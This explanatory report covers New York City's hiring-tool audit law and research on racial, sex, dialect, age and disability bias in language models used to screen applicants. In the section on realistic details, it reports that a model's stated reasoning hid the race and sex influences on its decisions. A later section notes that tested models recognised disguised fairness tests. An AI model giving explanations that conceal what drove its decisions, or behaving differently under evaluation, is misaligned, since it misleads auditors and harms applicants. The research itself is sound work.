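| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The audit would report perfect equality, although the men are four times as likely to get an interview.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. They work for Holistic AI, which later became one of the most common auditors under the law. The city's first draft had compared average scores. They argue that neither that measure nor its replacement can reliably detect bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report gaps at every possible cutoff, including those employers use.

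*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including what people do with the tool's output. They largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective," according to DLA Piper.

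The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency responsible. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law.

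The city had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. City staff hadn't followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them assess the audits.

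All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Comparing the two reviews therefore shows how well the city checked audits that existed, but not how many employers had illegally skipped one.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak because most of the test complaints never reached the agency. The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller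 had found.

Penalties appear to have posed little threat in the law's first two years. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare.

Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over the agency in early 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders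 a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### What auditors and employers say about the law

Auditors tend to defend the law as a starting point. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe its tests as a minimum. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to help employers comply, and they want other cities and states to learn from New York when writing similar laws. They also see problems with the data the law requires, the groups it covers and the way it measures bias.

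*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who conduct these audits, argues that calculations alone can't capture all the effects of a biased tool. The audits it describes therefore also examine who is responsible for the tool and how the company assesses the tool's risks. Auditing firms would earn more from longer compulsory audits, but their criticisms largely agree with those of independent researchers.

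Some people in the testing industry worried that the law would cover too much. Brad Schneider, a consulting executive, wrote in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that most companies have too many applicants to interview and need tests to identify the best ones. He thought the law could apply to almost any test and wanted to limit it to tools such as those based on AI, which may measure things with no prior reason to think they relate to the job.

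Vendors have used the audits in their marketing. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases," although the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. Another tool's dashboard marked every result green, for "clear," based only on test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had given a failing result.

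The best argument for the law is that it makes some results public. The pymetrics researchers needed the company's permission to study its models, and other vendors can refuse. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of tools from 22 vendors without asking any of them, and released the combined data.

### Laws in other places

Other governments have mostly chosen different requirements. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people of their use of AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban addresses discrimination directly, which New York's audit law doesn't, but Illinois doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios. The state drafted detailed rules on the notices but postponed them, and they were still on hold in June 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

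Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that covered decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The original version required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. In 2025, the legislature delayed the law's effective date.

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk and puts most of the duties on the companies that develop them. They must check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and assess whether the tool meets the law's requirements before they sell it. They can generally do this assessment without an outside auditor. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

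## Language models that pass simple bias tests for hiring

New York's auditors depend on employers and vendors for their data. Anyone with access to a language model can test it without such data by asking it to judge invented applicants. Researchers have adapted Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on employers by giving a model identical résumés under names that suggest different races or sexes, then comparing its answers.

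Recent models usually show little or no bias against Black or female applicants on the simplest hiring bias tests. That result can change when researchers add details about the employer or signal an applicant's background in another way. Some models also look fair only because they can't tell good candidates from bad ones.

### How the paired test works

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether that person should get a phone interview.

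The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in most of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in acceptance rates was therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions would divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the statistic is:

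(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would put this statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was also wider than the 1.6-point gap in the field experiment with 108 large US companies.

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models tested for sex bias favored women. Title VII forbids discrimination in either direction, so these gaps aren't harmless. The study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can't show how typical that model was of its generation.

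A model with an average gap near zero may still respond to names. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, accepted only the white candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black candidate in 904. These nearly cancel out in the average, but the model treated the two candidates differently in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of this may be random variation in the model's answers, which an auditor could check by submitting the same résumé twice under the same name.

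### What happened when researchers added realistic details

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that telling a model to disregard race and sex worked well to reduce bias in simple scenarios. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with 111 résumés of information technology workers and four instructions against bias. The gaps by race and sex were below 2 percentage points in all four of the downloadable models they tested.

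They then kept those instructions and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small. It was between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, although the gaps by sex were generally smaller. The largest gap in any experiment was 12 points.

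When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the researchers also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so its acceptance rates could not differ much by race, and the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

It isn't clear why these details matter. Meta's description welcomed people from all backgrounds, but removing such phrases left the gaps about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

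A recruiter who read the models' explanations would have seen no sign of the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but race and sex never appeared in its reasoning.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model reads a sample of 30 applications and suggests traits that might affect decisions. The software then writes versions of each application with and without a trait, and applies McNemar's test to the decisions. Using résumés from Karvonen and Marks paired with job descriptions, the researchers found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favor of women or Black candidates, which the models' reasoning mostly did not mention. One model also favored Spanish speakers, a trait the researchers had not specified. In many other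 cases the reasoning did cite the trait, so reading it can catch some bias.

### Editing race and sex out of a model's calculations

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people, then used the difference between the averages to find a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

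Let *v* be the activations for part of a résumé, and let *m* be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. The edit is:

edited *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*)*u*

Suppose texts about Black people average 4 along this direction and texts about white people average 2. The midpoint is 3, so résumés at 4.5 and 1.8 both move to 3. The rest of the information stays the same.

In the four downloadable models, this usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni group of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown.

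The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't use it. The edits also lowered models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers didn't test whether the edited models still picked good candidates, which matters because a model can achieve equal results by judging everyone inaccurately.

### Models that look neutral because they can't judge candidates

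In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster tested 13 versions of free AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Each version scored three invented résumés from 1 to 100 under names suggesting Black, Hispanic or white men and women. Grok 3 looked the most neutral. Changing the name made no difference to its average score on two of the three résumés.

Webster then removed the names and submitted each résumé for jobs it didn't fit. These are the average scores for a human resources (HR) manager job:

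| Candidate's background | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call center team manager | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Grok 3 barely distinguished an HR manager from people in other fields, so its equal scores for Black and white candidates are weak evidence of fairness.

Another experiment suggests why. Webster wrote two résumés for service workers applying to be a finance director. One was polished, and the other was full of financial terms used absurdly, as in a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the polished résumé 15 and the absurd one 92, apparently rewarding financial terms regardless of how they were used. GPT-4o gave both low scores.

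The experiments covered only three jobs, and the models date from mid-2025. But the problem applies to any audit that measures only gaps between groups. A tool that scored applicants at random would pass such an audit, as the randomly generated test data did in some of New York's published audits. Webster recommends testing for both bias and competence.

### Dialect and other clues to race

A person's name can hint at their race, and so can their dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests how language models respond to dialect. The researchers showed 12 models texts in African American English and in standard English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy," then asked what the writers were like.

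When asked directly about Black people, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "passionate," "intelligent" and "ambitious." Its top words for writers of African American English included "suspicious," "aggressive" and "ignorant." The language models tested also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback improved the models' direct statements about Black people but did not remove their prejudice against the dialect.

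Those models are now obsolete, but the pattern has persisted. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, they judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white names, but judged writers of African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than writers who said the same thing in standard English. All 19 models showed both differences.

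Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. That would explain the contrast, but the study didn't examine how developers trained the models. The hiring result for dialect also comes from only 15 pairs of short introductions. Since most people write résumés in standard English, the bias probably matters more when a model assesses chat messages or interview transcripts. An employer might have to justify a preference for standard English as a business necessity, just as the employer in *Griggs* had to justify its diploma rule.

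Deleting names from résumés doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on résumés without names and found that prominent clues in the text revealed a candidate's background every time. The models differed only when the clues were faint.

### Age and disability

Tests that vary only race and sex also miss other kinds of discrimination. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's race, sex and disability status directly. The models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, human employers penalized disabled applicants far more, giving them 41% fewer positive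 responses.

The researchers compared ten of these models with versions that had only learned to predict text. The extra training, called post-training, made the models much more responsive to qualifications. It also increased the advantages for women and Black candidates and the penalty for disabled candidates.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found a similar side effect for age, which it signaled through graduation dates. After post-training, models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. They also agreed with one another more, so the share of candidates they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

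### Tests of newer models

The most reassuring recent result comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job and loan applications and emergency medical cases. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests.

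To check that their method could find bias, the researchers planted artificial gaps of known size in some of the medical rankings, and the analysis reliably recovered the larger ones. They also disguised some tests by mixing candidates of different quality. When the candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But the models also ranked candidates as equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference.

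These results are good evidence that these models show little name-based bias when given simple prompts. But the prompts contained no company details, so the study doesn't show whether the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found persist in newer models.

Developers have also published tests, but not all of them apply to hiring. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a method for comparing a chatbot's responses to the same request from users with different names. This measures how the chatbot treats its users, but an employer needs to know how it judges job applicants.

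*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that demographic details can change a model's internal estimate of a user's competence even when its answers barely change. Such a change could be an early warning of bias, but it harms an applicant only if it eventually affects a decision.

### Whether the gaps are about race, and whether they are stable

Names can suggest social class as well as race. Webster cites research by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, who found that people are less likely to recognize a name as Black if it is common among children of highly educated Black mothers. An auditor who picks the most recognizable names may therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer background. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for Black candidates when they stated race directly, so class can't explain the whole advantage. Losing an interview because of a name does the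 same harm whether the name suggested race or class, but the distinction matters to anyone claiming racial discrimination.

Another objection is that the results depend on how the test is set up. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, company details changed the outcome. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest racial gap, or more. Rewording the instructions seemed to reverse one of their results, but the Black and white names in that comparison had mistakenly been attached to different applications, and the effect vanished once the researchers corrected for this.

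A model's bias can also depend on what it is asked. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini accepted women slightly more often than men. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that the same model estimated salaries $899 higher, on average, for the male versions of 2,484 résumés. The male and female versions also differed in their descriptions, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When the researchers tested gender markers separately from these descriptions in a smaller experiment, male names, titles and pronouns still raised salary estimates in some models. A model can therefore favor women for interviews and men for pay, so an audit of only one decision would miss the bias in the other.

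These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single test, but they don't justify dismissing the gaps, because real employers also use different prompts and ask different questions.

### From the laboratory to real hiring

Even a reliable gap in laboratory tests doesn't prove harm in real hiring. An employer may use the model only to summarize résumés, a recruiter may overrule it, and software vendors add their own instructions and scoring rules. The gap in actual hiring could therefore be smaller than in the laboratory, or larger if the employer interviews only a few top-ranked people.

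None of these experiments compares a language model's test results with records of whom an employer later interviewed or hired. The pymetrics models, which weren't language models, passed the company's own tests but still produced gaps in some jobs. Lawsuits may produce more evidence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims over its screening software.

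A test closer to actual use would examine the employer's whole system, with its real instructions, job descriptions and cutoff. It would include:

- **Different clues:** many names for each group, along with colleges, dialect, graduation dates and disability.
- **Different tasks:** every output the employer uses, such as scores, rankings and salary estimates, with the order of candidates varied.
- **Checks on the test itself:** repeated runs of the same application to measure random variation, and planted gaps to show what size of bias the test can detect.
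- **Checks on competence:** unsuitable and keyword-stuffed résumés that the system should score low.

The employer could then run the system on real applications while recruiters make their decisions without seeing its output. Comparing that output with the recruiters' decisions for each job would show whether the system would have changed who got an interview. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, as Bana suggests, would help show whether those changes would have been improvements.
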